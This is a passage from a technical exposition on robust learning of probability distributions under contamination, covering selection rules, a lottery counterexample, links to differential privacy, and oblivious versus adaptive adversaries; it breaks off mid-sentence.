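In the two-town example, if 10% of genuine donors were AB, adding 5% of false records could not push the AB share below 9.5%, but the observed share is 5%. Yatracos's rule doesn't use this fact because it treats a shortfall the same as an excess. We can instead score each candidate h by the smallest budget x that could explain the data, meaning that r(B) ≥ (1−x)h(B) for every Yatracos set B and every complement of one. The true town scores 0.05 and its rival 0.5.

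To see what this guarantees, ignore sampling error and suppose that p is on the list. Its score is at most η, so the winner ĥ also scores at most η. Let S be the set where p exceeds ĥ. Then

r(S) ≥ (1−η)p(S) and r(not S) ≥ (1−η)(1 − ĥ(S)).

Adding the two gives 1 ≥ (1−η)(1 + TV(p, ĥ)), so the error is at most η/(1−η), which matches the lower bound for proper learners. With a finite sample, a small allowance in each inequality covers the sampling error. However, if someone removes all the donors of one rare group, the true distribution scores 1, the worst possible value, whereas Yatracos's rule still has error at most 2η when p is on the list.

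An improper learner can do slightly better by using Bousquet and colleagues' selection method in step 3. Its error against p is then about η, because having h* on the list is almost as good as having p.

| Rule used in step 3 | Error against p | Error against r | At η = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yatracos | 2η | 3η | 0.10 and 0.15 |
| Smallest explaining budget | η/(1−η) | η + η/(1−η) | 0.053 and 0.103 |
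| Improper selection | η | 2η | 0.05 and 0.10 |

The table leaves out the ε terms. The guarantee in the last row matches what a learner would get by knowing r exactly and returning it, even though r may be impossible to learn. At η = 1/2 it is also the best possible, since added records can then make two distributions at distance 1 indistinguishable. For small η, the lower bound for improper learners is about η/2, which leaves a factor-of-two gap.

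### Knowing η

The subset algorithm never uses η. Given η = 0.05, it could consider only subsets containing about 93% of the first part, which would cut the number of subsets from 2^90800 to roughly 2^34000.

Other robust learners do take η as an input, but Chen and colleagues point out that η can't be estimated from the data when q is arbitrary. For example, false records that follow p can't be distinguished from genuine ones.

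If the contamination budget η is unknown, the factor α in the error bound grows to at most 3α. Suppose that for each known η, some learner has error at most αη + ε. Ben-David and colleagues run these learners with the guesses 0, ε/(8α), 2ε/(8α) and so on up to 1, each on its own sample, then apply Yatracos's rule to fresh records to choose among the outputs. The guess just above the true η gives an error of at most αη + ε/4, and selection raises this bound to 3αη + ε. For α = 2 and ε = 0.1 there are 161 guesses, and at η = 0.05 the bound is 0.4, compared with 0.2 when η is known.

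They adapted this from a more general method in Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*. That method converts any robust algorithm that needs a tight bound on η into one that needs none, with essentially the same accuracy, by reducing the problem to a geometric puzzle. It is useful for estimating quantities such as means, where there are no Yatracos sets to select with.

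A basic argument of this kind needs no extra records. Each guess has an output and an error radius, and the radius is valid whenever the guess is at least the true η. The learner chooses the smallest guess whose output agrees with the outputs of all larger guesses, where two outputs agree if their distance is at most the sum of their radii. The smallest guess g that is at least the true η passes this test, so the chosen guess is at most g. The chosen output is therefore within twice g's radius of g's output, and within three times g's radius of the truth.

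### When half the records or more are false

The bound 2η + ε is trivial once η is close to 1/2, because total variation distance is at most 1. The proof therefore only needs the first part to contain m genuine records when η is below about 1/2, which is why n₁ can be 2m without depending on η. The improper bound η + ε stays below 1 for larger η, but at η = 0.7 it allows the probability of an event to be wrong by 0.7.

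A learner can still be useful if it may give several answers. *Mixtures of Gaussians are Privately Learnable with a Polynomial Number of Samples* (2023) defines a list-decodable learner as one that receives additively contaminated samples and outputs a short list of distributions, at least one of which is close to p. The first two steps of the subset algorithm produce such a list if the first part is large enough to contain m genuine records. In the lottery with η = 0.9, one record in 20 is a genuine master ticket. A sample of 90 records therefore includes one with probability 99%, and the list then has at most 90 entries, one of which is exactly p.

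Budgets this large arise naturally in mixtures. If a population consists of ten equally common subgroups, 90% of the records are contamination for a learner estimating the distribution of any one of them. *Privately Learning Mixtures of Axis-Aligned Gaussians* (2021) mostly uses budgets close to 1.

For a general class, the length of the list can be exponential in m, but for Gaussians it can be much shorter. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), a list of length polynomial in 1/(1−η) is enough to estimate a Gaussian mean with nearly the smallest possible error. That error often has to grow without limit as the genuine share of the data goes to zero.

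## Why a learnable class can fail when mass is removed

Deletion can remove every record that identifies the clean distribution p, which adding records cannot do. The remaining records are all genuine, but nobody can learn p from them. Ben-David and colleagues built a learnable class where this happens at budgets so small that, for any approximation factor α, the error can exceed α times the budget.

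### A lottery with a rare master ticket

Each distribution in the class is a lottery with blanks, numbered tickets and one master ticket. A whole number j sets the proportions through a function g that grows faster than linearly. In the table, g(t) = 100t².

| Ticket | Probability | For j = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 1 − 1/j | 0.9 |
| Numbered | 1/j − 1/g(j) | 0.0999 |
| Master | 1/g(j) | 0.0001 |

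The class contains one lottery for every j and every finite set of whole numbers. The blanks are the same in every lottery. The numbered tickets carry the numbers in the set, also show j, and are all equally likely. The master ticket names the set, and no two lotteries share a master ticket.

Clean samples make this class easy to learn. A learner that sees a master ticket outputs the lottery it names, with error 0. A learner that sees none answers "always blank", with error 1/j. If 1/j is at most the target accuracy ε, both answers are good enough. If 1/j is larger than ε, then j is below 1/ε, so the master ticket has probability at least 1/g(1/ε), and

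n = g(1/ε)·ln(1/δ)

draws contain it with probability at least 1−δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 184,000 draws. With this g the sample size grows like 1/ε², the same rate as for estimating the bias of a coin. A slower-growing g brings it as close to 1/ε as one likes.

### Deleting one ticket in 10,000

Now let j = 10 and suppose an adversary removes the master ticket, which takes a budget of η = 0.0001. The sampled distribution r gives a blank with probability 0.9001 and a numbered ticket with probability 0.0999. The learner must infer the hidden set from the numbered tickets alone, and the argument about drums of tickets applies to that part of the distribution.

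If the hidden set holds 2n of 4n possible numbers, then after n draws some other set fits the data equally well and shares only the seen numbers with the true one. The two lotteries are at least 0.0999/2, or about 0.05, apart in TV, so any output of the learner has error at least 0.025 on one of them. If we choose the hidden set at random, the error is therefore at least 0.025 with probability at least one half. This holds for every n because the class contains hidden sets of every size.

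The bound of 0.0125 that Lechner and Ben-David published, for failure probabilities under 1/7, is a little weaker because it goes through the average error. Ben-David and colleagues use that figure, and it is already 125 times the budget. For larger j the ratio gets worse:

| j | Budget needed | Unavoidable error | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 125 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00125 | 1,250 |
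| 1,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.000125 | 12,500 |

In general the ratio is about g(j)/(8j), which grows without limit because g is superlinear, so no constant α works for the whole class. A guarantee of αη + ε with α = 100 fails at j = 10, since 100 × 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.011 is below 0.0125. Raising α to 1,000 avoids this failure, but the guarantee still fails at j = 100.

The blanks keep the class learnable. If we dropped them, gave every master ticket probability 0.0001, and spread the rest over the hidden set, deleting the master ticket would cause a much larger error of at least 0.25. But removal could not defeat a learner that is allowed α = 20,000, because a budget of 0.00005 or more makes that guarantee trivial and a smaller one leaves the master ticket at least half its probability. To defeat every α, the class needs arbitrarily rare master tickets. To stay learnable, it must give the hidden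 set less weight as the master ticket gets rarer.

Telling the learner the budget doesn't help. For every α, Ben-David and colleagues give a learnable class (the same construction with g(t) = 32αt²) for which no learner achieves error αη + ε at any known positive budget η up to 1/(16α). For α = 10, that covers every budget up to 0.00625. The class here depends on α, whereas the first result uses one class for every α.

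### How a distance of 0.0001 can matter so much

The distribution r is hard to learn even though it is within 0.0001 of p, which the learner could easily have learned. TV distance bounds how much the probability of an event can differ between p and r in a single draw, but the distance between their samples grows with the number of draws. A sample of 46,000 draws from p contains a master ticket with probability 99%, while a sample of that size from r never does, so the two samples are at distance 0.99.

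The clean-data learner depends on this event. It has to wait for a ticket of probability η, which takes several times 1/η draws, so the general bound of δ + nη on its failure probability exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

The clean distribution p is a good answer to r, with error 0.0001, and a learner that knew r exactly could find a member of the class that close. With enough data, the sample frequencies would do almost as well. If the hidden set has 1,000 numbers, about 265,000 draws bring their average error to 0.01, but if it has 10 million numbers, that takes about 2.5 billion draws. Since the set can have any finite size, no fixed number of draws is enough for every set.

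The subset algorithm protects every learnable class from added records, but it fails here because no subset of the records left after the deletion contains the master ticket. The clean-data learner outputs "always blank" on every subset, so the selection step has only that candidate to choose from. Its error is 0.0999, about a thousand times the budget.

### Is the class too contrived to matter?

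This class is not a realistic model of data such as blood groups or heights, because it depends on a rare outcome that describes all the others and on hidden sets of unlimited size. If the domain has a fixed finite number of outcomes, every class can be learned from sample frequencies, with or without contamination, so the strict counterexample no longer applies.

A milder version of the problem remains when j = 10 and the ticket numbers run only up to 40 million. On clean data, 46,000 draws identify the lottery with probability 99%. After the deletion, any learner needs at least 10 million draws to reach an error of 0.0125 with a failure probability below 1/7. Something similar could happen in a real database if one record in 10,000 is a header explaining how to read the rest, and a clean-up script drops records with an unusual format.

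*Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable* (Bun et al., 2024) also uses this kind of construction, which it calls a trapdoor, to study private learning. Most draws from a distribution in its class come from a component that gives very little information about the whole distribution.

The counterexample rules out a general theorem that every learnable class of distributions is robust, although such a theorem holds for binary classifiers. For distributions, a proof of robustness must use some further property of the class, and many familiar classes have such a property.

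Gaussians remain learnable when a small amount of mass is removed. Every draw carries some information about the mean and variance, so deleting one record in 10,000 can't hide them. Their Yatracos sets have finite VC dimension, so minimum distance selection learns them with an error of at most 2η + ε against p. At η = 0.0001, the contamination adds at most 0.0002 to the error.

Mixtures of two Gaussians on a line behave the same way. The difference between two such mixtures is a weighted sum of four Gaussian curves, and a sum of m such curves crosses zero at most 2(m−1) times. Here that means at most six crossings, which divide the line into at most seven pieces. No Yatracos set can therefore contain exactly every other point in a row of eight, so the VC dimension is at most 7. For mixtures of k Gaussians, the same count gives a bound of 4k−1. The VC dimension is also finite in higher dimensions.

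If an adversary deletes a mixture component of weight 0.0001, the learner's total variation error grows by only about 0.0001. Deleting the master ticket increases the error far more because the ticket describes the other 10% of the lottery.

### Robustness to removal is enough

TV contamination lets the adversary both remove and add mass, so it is at least as harmful as removal alone. However, it does not make any additional classes unlearnable. Ben-David and colleagues proved that any class learnable under removal with factor α is also learnable under TV contamination with factor 2α + 4.

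The proof uses the subset algorithm with the removal-robust learner in place of the clean-data learner. Suppose r is at distance η from a member p of the class. Then r = (1−η)c + ηb, where c is what remains of p after removing mass η, and b is the part of r that does not come from p. One subset of the first part of the sample consists of exactly the records drawn from c, and the learner's output h* on that subset is within αη of c, up to sampling error. Since c is within η of r, h* is within (α+1)η of r, up to the same error.

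The factor depends on the selection rule. Yatracos's rule multiplies the best candidate's distance by 3, which gives a factor of 3α + 3. The published proof uses this rule but omits one distance that must still be added, so it doesn't establish the stated factor of 2α + 4. The improper selection rule of Bousquet and colleagues fixes this by multiplying the distance by only 2, which gives 2α + 2, smaller than the stated factor. With α = 2 and η = 0.01, the error bound is 0.02 + ε under removal. Under TV contamination, it is 0.06 + ε with improper selection and 0.09 + ε with Yatracos's rule.

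So a class that remains learnable when mass is removed also remains learnable under any change an oblivious adversary can make within a TV budget. Added records affect only the constant in the error bound, so a proof of robustness can otherwise ignore them.

### Finite covers

If a class has a finite cover at every scale s (a finite list with an entry within s of each member), it is robustly learnable with factor 3. When r is within η of the class, some entry is within η + s of r, and Yatracos's rule finds a distribution within 3(η + s) of r, plus sampling error. The learner picks s so that 3s is less than ε, which leaves room for the sampling error.

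For example, suppose heights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 7 cm and a mean between 150 and 190 cm. Two such Gaussians whose means differ by 0.175 cm are 0.01 apart in TV. A grid of 115 means spaced 0.35 cm apart is therefore a cover at scale 0.01.

The class of lotteries has no such cover. When j = 10, any two of the lotteries with hidden sets {1}, {2}, {3} and so on agree only on the blanks, so they are 0.1 apart. No distribution can be within 0.04 of two of them, so a finite list of distributions would miss all but finitely many of these lotteries.

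A finite cover is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the mean height can be any real number, the Gaussians have no finite cover, because means far enough apart give distributions at distance almost 1. They are still robustly learnable, since the VC dimension of their Yatracos sets is finite. One can also learn them by using the median of a first batch of records to narrow the mean to a short interval, which a finite grid covers.

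### Pure differential privacy

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two data sets, x and x′, that differ in one record. For every set B of possible outputs, the algorithm must satisfy

P(output in B, given x) ≤ e^λ · P(output in B, given x′) + κ.

Here λ is the privacy loss and κ is a small slack. Pure differential privacy requires κ = 0, and approximate differential privacy allows κ > 0. Whether privacy implies robustness depends on whether κ is zero.

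Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class with a purely private learner is robustly learnable with factor 3. The first step, due to Bun, Kamath, Steinke and Wu, shows that such a class has a finite cover at every scale:

1. Take a packing at scale s, which is a set of members of the class that are all more than s apart. Draw a ball of radius s/2 around each one. No two balls overlap.
2. Given n records from any of these members, the private learner outputs a distribution inside that member's ball with probability at least 9/10.
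3. Fix one data set. Changing all n of its records, one at a time, turns it into any other and changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^(λn). So on the fixed data set, the learner lands in each ball with probability at least 0.9·e^(−λn).
4. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the packing has at most (10/9)·e^(λn) members.

If we add members to a packing until no more fit, every member of the class is within s of some member of the packing, so the packing is also a cover.

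The cover can be enormous, but the number of records needed to choose from it grows only with the logarithm of its size. Suppose a private learner with λ = 1 uses 1,000 records to reach the accuracy that the proof requires for ε = 0.1. The cover then has at most about e^1000 entries, and Yatracos's rule needs about 1.6 million records to choose among them. Replacing Yatracos's rule with a private selection method gives a learner that is both purely private and robust, and it keeps the factor of 3.

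The lottery class therefore has no purely private learner. Such a learner would have to give every possible answer at least some fixed positive probability on every data set. Because the class contains infinitely many lotteries that are far apart, those probabilities would add up to more than 1.

### Compression and approximate privacy are not enough

The lottery class has a sample compression scheme that needs only one record. The encoder sends the master ticket if the sample contains one and a blank otherwise. The decoder outputs the lottery that the master ticket identifies or, if it gets a blank, "always blank". The class still isn't robustly learnable, so a compression scheme for clean samples doesn't guarantee robustness here, although it does in binary classification.

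Robust compression is a stronger condition that does guarantee robust learnability. A compression scheme is robust up to level τ if it also succeeds when the samples come from any distribution within τ of the class. Ben-David and colleagues quote a theorem by Ashtiani and co-authors that a class with such a scheme is robustly learnable with a factor equal to the larger of 3 and 2/τ. For τ = 0.1 the factor is 20, so the guarantee is trivial once η reaches 0.05. The lottery class has no robust compression scheme for any τ.

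Approximate privacy doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the lottery class has an approximately private learner. The learner estimates how often each ticket appears with a stability-based histogram, which adds noise and suppresses very rare items. If some master ticket's estimated frequency is at least 1/(2g(1/ε)), the learner outputs the lottery named on that ticket. Otherwise it outputs "always blank". Seeing the master ticket once is no longer enough, because the output would then depend on one person's record. But with j = 10 and a million draws, the master ticket appears about 100 times, so a single record hardly affects the output.

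A private learner can still fail when mass is removed, because privacy guarantees stability against a change to one record, and that guarantee weakens rapidly as more records change. In a sample of a million, a budget of 0.0001 removes about 100 records.

### Every learnable class is approximately privately learnable

Like the lottery class, every learnable class has an approximately private learner. Afzali and colleagues proved this in October 2026, settling a conjecture that Hassan Ashtiani made in 2022. Some learnable classes are not robust to removal, so approximate privacy can't guarantee that robustness.

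Their method starts from an ordinary learner with no privacy protection:

1. Split the records into blocks and run the ordinary learner on each block. Most of the outputs are close to p, and one person's record affects only one of them.
2. From each output, draw a synthetic data set of ℓ records, using shared randomness so that most of the synthetic data sets are identical.
3. Release the most common synthetic data set with a private method that works when one value is far ahead of the rest.
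4. Run the ordinary learner on the released data.

The second step is the main one, because distributions that are close but not equal have to produce exactly the same data. The proof uses a coupling adapted from Angel and Spinka, which can be pictured as throwing darts uniformly at random at a board on which the densities of all the distributions are drawn. The sample from each distribution is the horizontal position of the first dart that lands under its curve. This is rejection sampling, so each sample follows the right distribution. For two distributions at distance t, the area under both curves is 1−t and the area under at least one is 1+t. The first dart to land under either curve is therefore under both with probability (1−t)/(1+t), and the two samples differ with probability at most 2t/(1+t).

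For two towns at distance 0.1, this gives 0.18. Under the optimal coupling, the samples would differ only 10% of the time, but that coupling handles one pair at a time, while the darts work for any number of distributions together. If no single board can hold all the densities, as with the class of all distributions on single points, a board can be built from the outputs at hand, and the resulting couplings are provably consistent with each other.

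In the theorem, a dart picks a whole data set of ℓ records, where ℓ is the number the ordinary learner needs for accuracy ε/3. The distance between data sets grows with ℓ, so the ordinary learner must be accurate to about 1/(512ℓ) on each block. If the ordinary learner's sample size grows like 1/ε², the private sample size grows like 1/ε⁴.

The theorem covers every class with one method, but its bound on the number of records is very large. For the lottery class at ε = 0.1, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁸ records before the factors for privacy and confidence, whereas the histogram learner needs on the order of 10,000 records times similar factors.

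Two members of the research team independently found the first proof, which covers countable domains, by prompting the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal Gemini model produced a similar algorithm. The team checked the proof and extended it to general domains.

The paper also has a version for robust learning, in which every robustly learnable class is robustly learnable under approximate privacy as well. Adding approximate privacy does not make any other class robustly learnable.

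### No dimension decides which classes are learnable

Lechner and Ben-David proved in 2023 that no number separates fragile classes of distributions from robust ones the way the VC dimension separates learnable classes of binary classifiers from unlearnable ones.

A dimension here is any rule that gives each learnable class a whole number D, such that some function f(D, ε, δ) bounds the sample size needed to learn every class with that number. Given any such f, the proof constructs a class that breaks the bound. For each k, let F(k) be one more than the largest of f(1, 1/k, 1/7), …, f(k, 1/k, 1/7). For every k ≥ 8, the class contains the distributions that give a blank with probability 1 − 8/k and otherwise a random number from a hidden subset of the first 4F(k) whole numbers.

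This class is learnable because, for any ε, "always blank" is accurate enough for all large k, which leaves only finitely many lotteries. But by the same lower bound as in the counterexample, reaching accuracy 1/k takes at least F(k) draws. Whatever number D the rule gives this class, F(k) exceeds f(D, 1/k, 1/7) for every k ≥ D, which contradicts the claim that f(D, 1/k, 1/7) draws are enough.

A weaker goal is a test that distinguishes learnable classes from unlearnable ones without giving sample sizes. The VC dimension provides such a test for classifiers. A class is unlearnable if it shatters sets of every finite size, and for each size, finitely many classifiers are enough to show that it does.

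Suppose a test classifies a class of distributions as unlearnable exactly when the class satisfies every statement on a list, and finitely many members of a class are enough to demonstrate each statement. Lechner and Ben-David show that no such test is correct for every class. For each k, the class of all lotteries that give a blank with probability 1 − 1/k and otherwise a number from any finite set is unlearnable. If the test is correct, this class satisfies the k-th statement, and finitely many of its lotteries demonstrate that. The union of these finite groups over all k satisfies every statement, so the test classifies it as unlearnable. But the union is learnable, because for any ε, all its lotteries with k ≥ 1/ε are within total variation distance ε of always giving a blank, and only finitely many others remain.

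The classes constructed in both proofs are also robustly learnable with factor 3. So no such number or list of statements can identify the classes that are robustly learnable with that factor either.

These arguments assume a single criterion for all accuracies. Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, pointed out that the arguments don't rule out a scale-sensitive dimension, which has a separate value for each accuracy ε. Such dimensions exist for learning real-valued functions, but Lechner and Ben-David (February 2026), in *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning*, ruled out scale-sensitive combinatorial dimensions for learning distributions.

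## Adversaries that see the sample before corrupting it

Most of the guarantees so far assume an oblivious adversary, whose budget η limits how much it can change the distribution. The number of corrupt records in the sample is therefore random, with mean ηn. An adaptive adversary reads all n records and can then alter at most ηn of them.

### Imitating an oblivious adversary

Suppose an oblivious adversary changes a town's shares of O, A and "other" from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). An adaptive adversary can produce data with the same distribution by taking a clean sample and independently changing each O record to "other" with probability 0.2. Every record is then an independent draw from the changed shares.

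The optimal coupling gives such a recipe for any clean p and any r within η of it. For each clean record X, the adversary draws Y from its conditional distribution given X. A record changes with probability TV(p, r), so the number of changes K averages at most ηn, and a Chernoff bound gives

P(K > (1+c)ηn) ≤ exp(−c²ηn/3) for any c between 0 and 1.

For n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the oblivious adversary makes more than 1,200 changes with probability below two in a million, so a learner that tolerates 1,200 adaptive changes also tolerates the oblivious adversary.

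An adaptive adversary with a budget of exactly 1,000 changes has to undo any changes beyond that number, about 12 on average. If the learner uses only 100 of the 10,000 records, chosen at random, the probability that it uses at least one of those 12 is at most 0.12. Blanc and Valiant prove more generally that, for every type of corruption they consider, the adversary has to undo at most 5√n changes on average.

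### What an adaptive adversary can do that an oblivious one can't

With a budget of one half, an adaptive adversary who sees 10,000 flips of a fair coin can change every flip that shows the rarer face, so that the sample is all heads or all tails, each with probability 1/2. Independent draws from a single distribution can't produce this behavior, but an oblivious adversary can, by choosing at random between the distributions "always heads" and "always tails". Random choices of this kind don't help the adversary, because a learner that succeeds against every oblivious corruption also succeeds against one chosen at random.

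With a budget of 0.02, an adaptive adversary can almost always make a sample of 10,000 fair coin flips contain exactly 5,000 heads. An oblivious adversary can't, even if it picks its corruption at random, because the flips are still independent draws from a coin that can land either way, so the number of heads varies. However, a learner that looks at only 100 random flips from the adaptively corrupted sample sees almost nothing unusual, because the number of heads among them has variance 24.75, compared with 25 for independent flips.

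Blanc and Valiant prove a theorem based on this observation. Suppose an algorithm works against an oblivious adversary using n records. If we collect a larger sample of m records and run the algorithm on n of them chosen at random, it works against the corresponding adaptive adversary with the same η.

### Prices for corruption

Blanc and Valiant describe all kinds of corruption with a cost function ρ(x, y) for changing record x into record y, which is infinite if the adversary may not make that change. An adaptive adversary may make any changes to the sample for which the average of ρ per record is at most 1. An oblivious adversary may choose any distribution that has a coupling with the clean one under which the expected value of ρ is at most 1.

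Suppose each change uses 1/η units of budget, and the budget averages one unit per record. The adaptive adversary can then alter at most ηn of the n records. The oblivious adversary uses P(X ≠ Y)/η units in expectation, and some coupling of X and Y keeps this at most 1 exactly when their distributions are within η in total variation distance.

| Corruption | Price of a change | d |
| --- | --- | --- |
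| Replacing records | 1/η for any change | number of possible records |
| Removing records | 1/η to blank out a record | 2 |
| Flipping yes/no labels | 1/η to flip a label | 2 |
| Adding records | free to fill in a blank, which a fraction η of the records are | number of possible records |

The adversary can't make changes that the table doesn't list. The last column gives the degree d, the largest number of values that any one record could have after corruption, including its original value. For removal, d is 2, because the adversary can only keep a record or delete it. For addition, d is the size of the domain, because the adversary can fill a blank with any value.

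The theorem needs a sample of order

m = n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴,

where ε is the allowed gap between the algorithm's success probabilities against the two adversaries, not its accuracy. For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and d = 2, this is about 5 × 10¹⁵ records before the unspecified constant. If each record consists of 100 measurements stored in 16 bits each, then d = 2¹⁶⁰⁰ and the bound is 2.56 million times larger. Nobody can collect that much data, so the theorem's practical value depends on how loose the bound is. The algorithm still runs only once, on n records, so the method adds little computation beyond choosing the records. Blanc and Valiant suggest trying it when one doesn't know which kind of corruption to expect.

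### Where the fourth power comes from

The proof shows that a random subsample of adaptively corrupted data is close to data produced by a random choice among oblivious corruptions. The argument considers revealing k random records of the corrupted sample. In the example where the sample is all heads or all tails, one record shows which of the two oblivious corruptions to use. In general, the proof needs two facts about the other records, given the revealed ones.

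The n records that the algorithm uses must be nearly independent. The pinning lemma, which researchers in statistical physics and optimisation found separately, guarantees this for some k of order at most n² ln d/ε².

Their common distribution must also be one that the oblivious adversary could have chosen. Given the clean version of a revealed record, the corrupted version has at most d possible values, so it carries at most ln d nats of information about the rest of the clean sample. The k revealed records therefore bias the rest only slightly if m is of order n²k ln d/ε². Substituting the value of k gives m of order n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴.

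Some dependence on d is unavoidable with subsampling. For the usual budgets, Blanc and Valiant construct algorithms for which subsampling fails unless m is at least about n·ln d, up to logarithmic factors. Against such an algorithm, an adaptive adversary can add records that resemble the genuine ones in the sample, which an oblivious adversary can't see.

The theorem also covers adversaries with partial knowledge, such as a clerk who inserts false records one at a time, seeing only the earlier entries. Such an adversary is at least as strong as an oblivious one and no stronger than an adaptive one.

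### Counting the tickets in a drum

Blanc and Valiant show that the sample size has to grow polynomially for some tasks, such as estimating the number of equally likely outcomes. An example is deciding whether a drum holds all the tickets numbered 1 to 1,000,000 or an unknown 100,000 of them, when the adversary can remove half of the data.

Against an oblivious adversary, the learner can tell the drums apart by counting pairs of matching draws. 3,000 draws form about 4.5 million pairs. In the large drum, removal at most doubles the probability of any ticket, so a pair matches with probability at most 1/500,000 and the expected number of matches is at most 9. In the small drum, a pair matches with probability at least 1/100,000 whatever the adversary removes, so the expected number is at least 45. Guessing the small drum when there are more than 25 matches, and the large drum otherwise, is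 almost always correct.

An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats. About 79,400 different tickets appear in 158,000 draws from the small drum, so the adversary can delete half the records and leave 79,000 with no repeats. It can do the same to 158,000 draws from the large drum. The small drum could hold any 100,000 of the million numbers, so both remaining samples look like a random selection from the million. The learner can't tell the drums apart with 79,000 records, although 3,000 were enough before.

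For a drum with up to K tickets, the learner needs about √K records against oblivious removal and about K against adaptive removal, up to logarithmic factors. The degree d is 2 here, so the domain size doesn't cause the increase from n to about n². The best exponent in a general theorem therefore lies between 2 and 4.

### Testing whether a Gaussian mean is zero

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller gap in a more standard problem. Each record is drawn from a D-dimensional Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, and the tester must decide whether the mean is 0 or at least Δ away from it. With clean data this takes on the order of √D/Δ² records, far fewer than the D/Δ² needed to learn the mean, and the tester only has to check whether the sample mean is unusually far from 0.

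Up to logarithmic factors, and for η somewhat smaller than Δ, the required sample sizes are:

- against an adaptive adversary, the larger of √D/Δ² and Dη²/Δ⁴;
- against an oblivious adversary, the largest of √D/Δ², Dη³/Δ⁴ and M, where M is the smaller of D^(2/3)η^(2/3)/Δ^(8/3) and Dη/Δ².

Suppose Δ and η are both close to 1/√D. The oblivious formula then gives a sample size of D^(3/2), and the adaptive formula gives D², which is the oblivious sample size raised to the power 4/3. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the tester needs about a million records against the oblivious adversary and 100 million against the adaptive one.

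Let G be the sum of the genuine records and B the sum of the false ones, both as vectors. The squared length of the total is |G|² + 2G·B + |B|². When the mean is 0, G points in a random direction, and an oblivious adversary has to choose B without knowing that direction, so in 10,000 dimensions the cosine of the angle between G and B is typically about 0.01 in absolute value. An adaptive adversary can align B with G, which makes the total longer than expected, as if the mean weren't 0.

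If the false records have to pass as genuine, the term G·B can reach about ηn^(3/2)√D for the adaptive adversary but only about n√(ηD) for the oblivious one. The adaptive value is larger by a factor of about √(ηn), the square root of the number of false records.

A tester can also lose this advantage by accident. Robust methods usually delete suspicious records after examining the whole sample, which makes the remaining genuine records depend on the false ones. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample, using one part to decide which directions look suspicious and filtering only the other.

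Testing the mean takes more records against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one, even if the adaptive adversary can only add records. This gap seems to disappear for fast algorithms. Canonne and colleagues give a quadratic-time test that nearly matches the adaptive formula, and they prove that a broad family of efficient methods needs that many records even against an oblivious adversary. Their better test for the oblivious case relies on a step with no known fast algorithm. For estimating the mean, the required sample size is of the same order for both adversaries.

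Canonne and colleagues suggest that hiding a data set from an attacker may partly protect against poisoned training data, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy doesn't add much robustness. The two views are compatible because secrecy can reduce the required sample size by a polynomial factor but, on a finite domain, by no more than that.

### A class that adaptive addition makes unlearnable

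On an infinite domain, the gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries can be infinite. Lechner and colleagues proved this with the lottery class from the previous section, in which a rare master ticket identifies the hidden set of numbers. The subset algorithm learns this class when an oblivious adversary adds records, but no algorithm can learn it when an adaptive adversary adds them, whatever the approximation factor α.

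The proof starts from an adversary who removes records. Let p be a lottery with j = 10 and a hidden set of two trillion numbers, and let p′ be a lottery with the same j whose hidden set is a random half of p's. Both give their master tickets probability 0.0001. A million draws from either lottery include about 100,000 numbered tickets, and the probability that any number repeats is below 1%. If the adversary deletes the master tickets, the remaining records look alike, because both samples consist of blanks and a random selection of different numbers.

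An adversary who can only add records can cause the same confusion by adding the tickets that a removing adversary would have deleted from the other lottery. If the sample comes from p, the adversary adds master tickets for p′, and vice versa. The adversary also adds some ordinary tickets so that the totals don't reveal which lottery the sample came from. Either way, the learner sees blanks, numbered tickets and two sorts of master ticket, and can't tell which sort is genuine.

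The adversary needs to see the sample because its false master tickets must pass a check against the numbered tickets. If the true lottery is p, the adversary picks a half-sized set that contains every number in the sample and adds that set's master ticket. An oblivious adversary would have to choose the set before seeing the sample, so about half of the numbered tickets would fall outside it and the subset algorithm would reject the false lottery.

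As with oblivious removal, every learner then has an error of at least 0.025 on one of the two lotteries with probability close to one half, and the ratio of error to budget grows without limit as j grows. Here the adversary adds about 100 master tickets to a million records, so a budget of 0.0002 is more than enough, and the error is at least 125 times the budget.

This argument uses a different strategy for each lottery, but Lechner and colleagues also construct a single adversary that defeats every learner. A p-batch is the set of records that the removing adversary would delete from a sample of p, and a p′-batch is the same for p′. The new adversary adds k batches, of which u are p-batches and the rest are p′-batches, with u drawn uniformly from the integers 0 to k. The sample then contains u + 1 p-batches if p is true and u if p′ is true. The distributions of these two counts are only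 1/(k+1) apart in TV. With k = 9, they are 0.1 apart, at nine times the original budget.

The answers to whether every learnable class stays learnable, with error proportional to η, are now:

| | Adding records | Removing records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious adversary | yes | no |
| Adaptive adversary | no | no |

Blanc and Valiant's theorem is consistent with the "no" for adaptive addition because its sample-size bound, n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, is infinite for the lottery class. For addition, d is the number of possible records, and the class has infinitely many master tickets. If we allow only numbers up to two trillion, each subset of them still needs its own master ticket, so ln d is at least about 1.4 × 10¹². The bound is then finite, but it includes a factor (ln d)² of at least about 2 × 10²⁴.

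For removal, d is 2 on any domain, including infinite ones, so a class that stays learnable under oblivious removal also stays learnable under adaptive removal.

### Testing two known distributions

Seeing the sample helps the adversary much less when the tester knows both p and p′ and only has to tell them apart. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for any fixed δ₀ > 0, the sample size needed against an adaptive adversary with budget η lies between the sizes needed against oblivious adversaries with budgets (1−δ₀)η and (1+δ₀)η, up to constant factors that depend only on δ₀. The result holds for addition, removal and TV contamination.

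A simple test shows why. Give each record x the score

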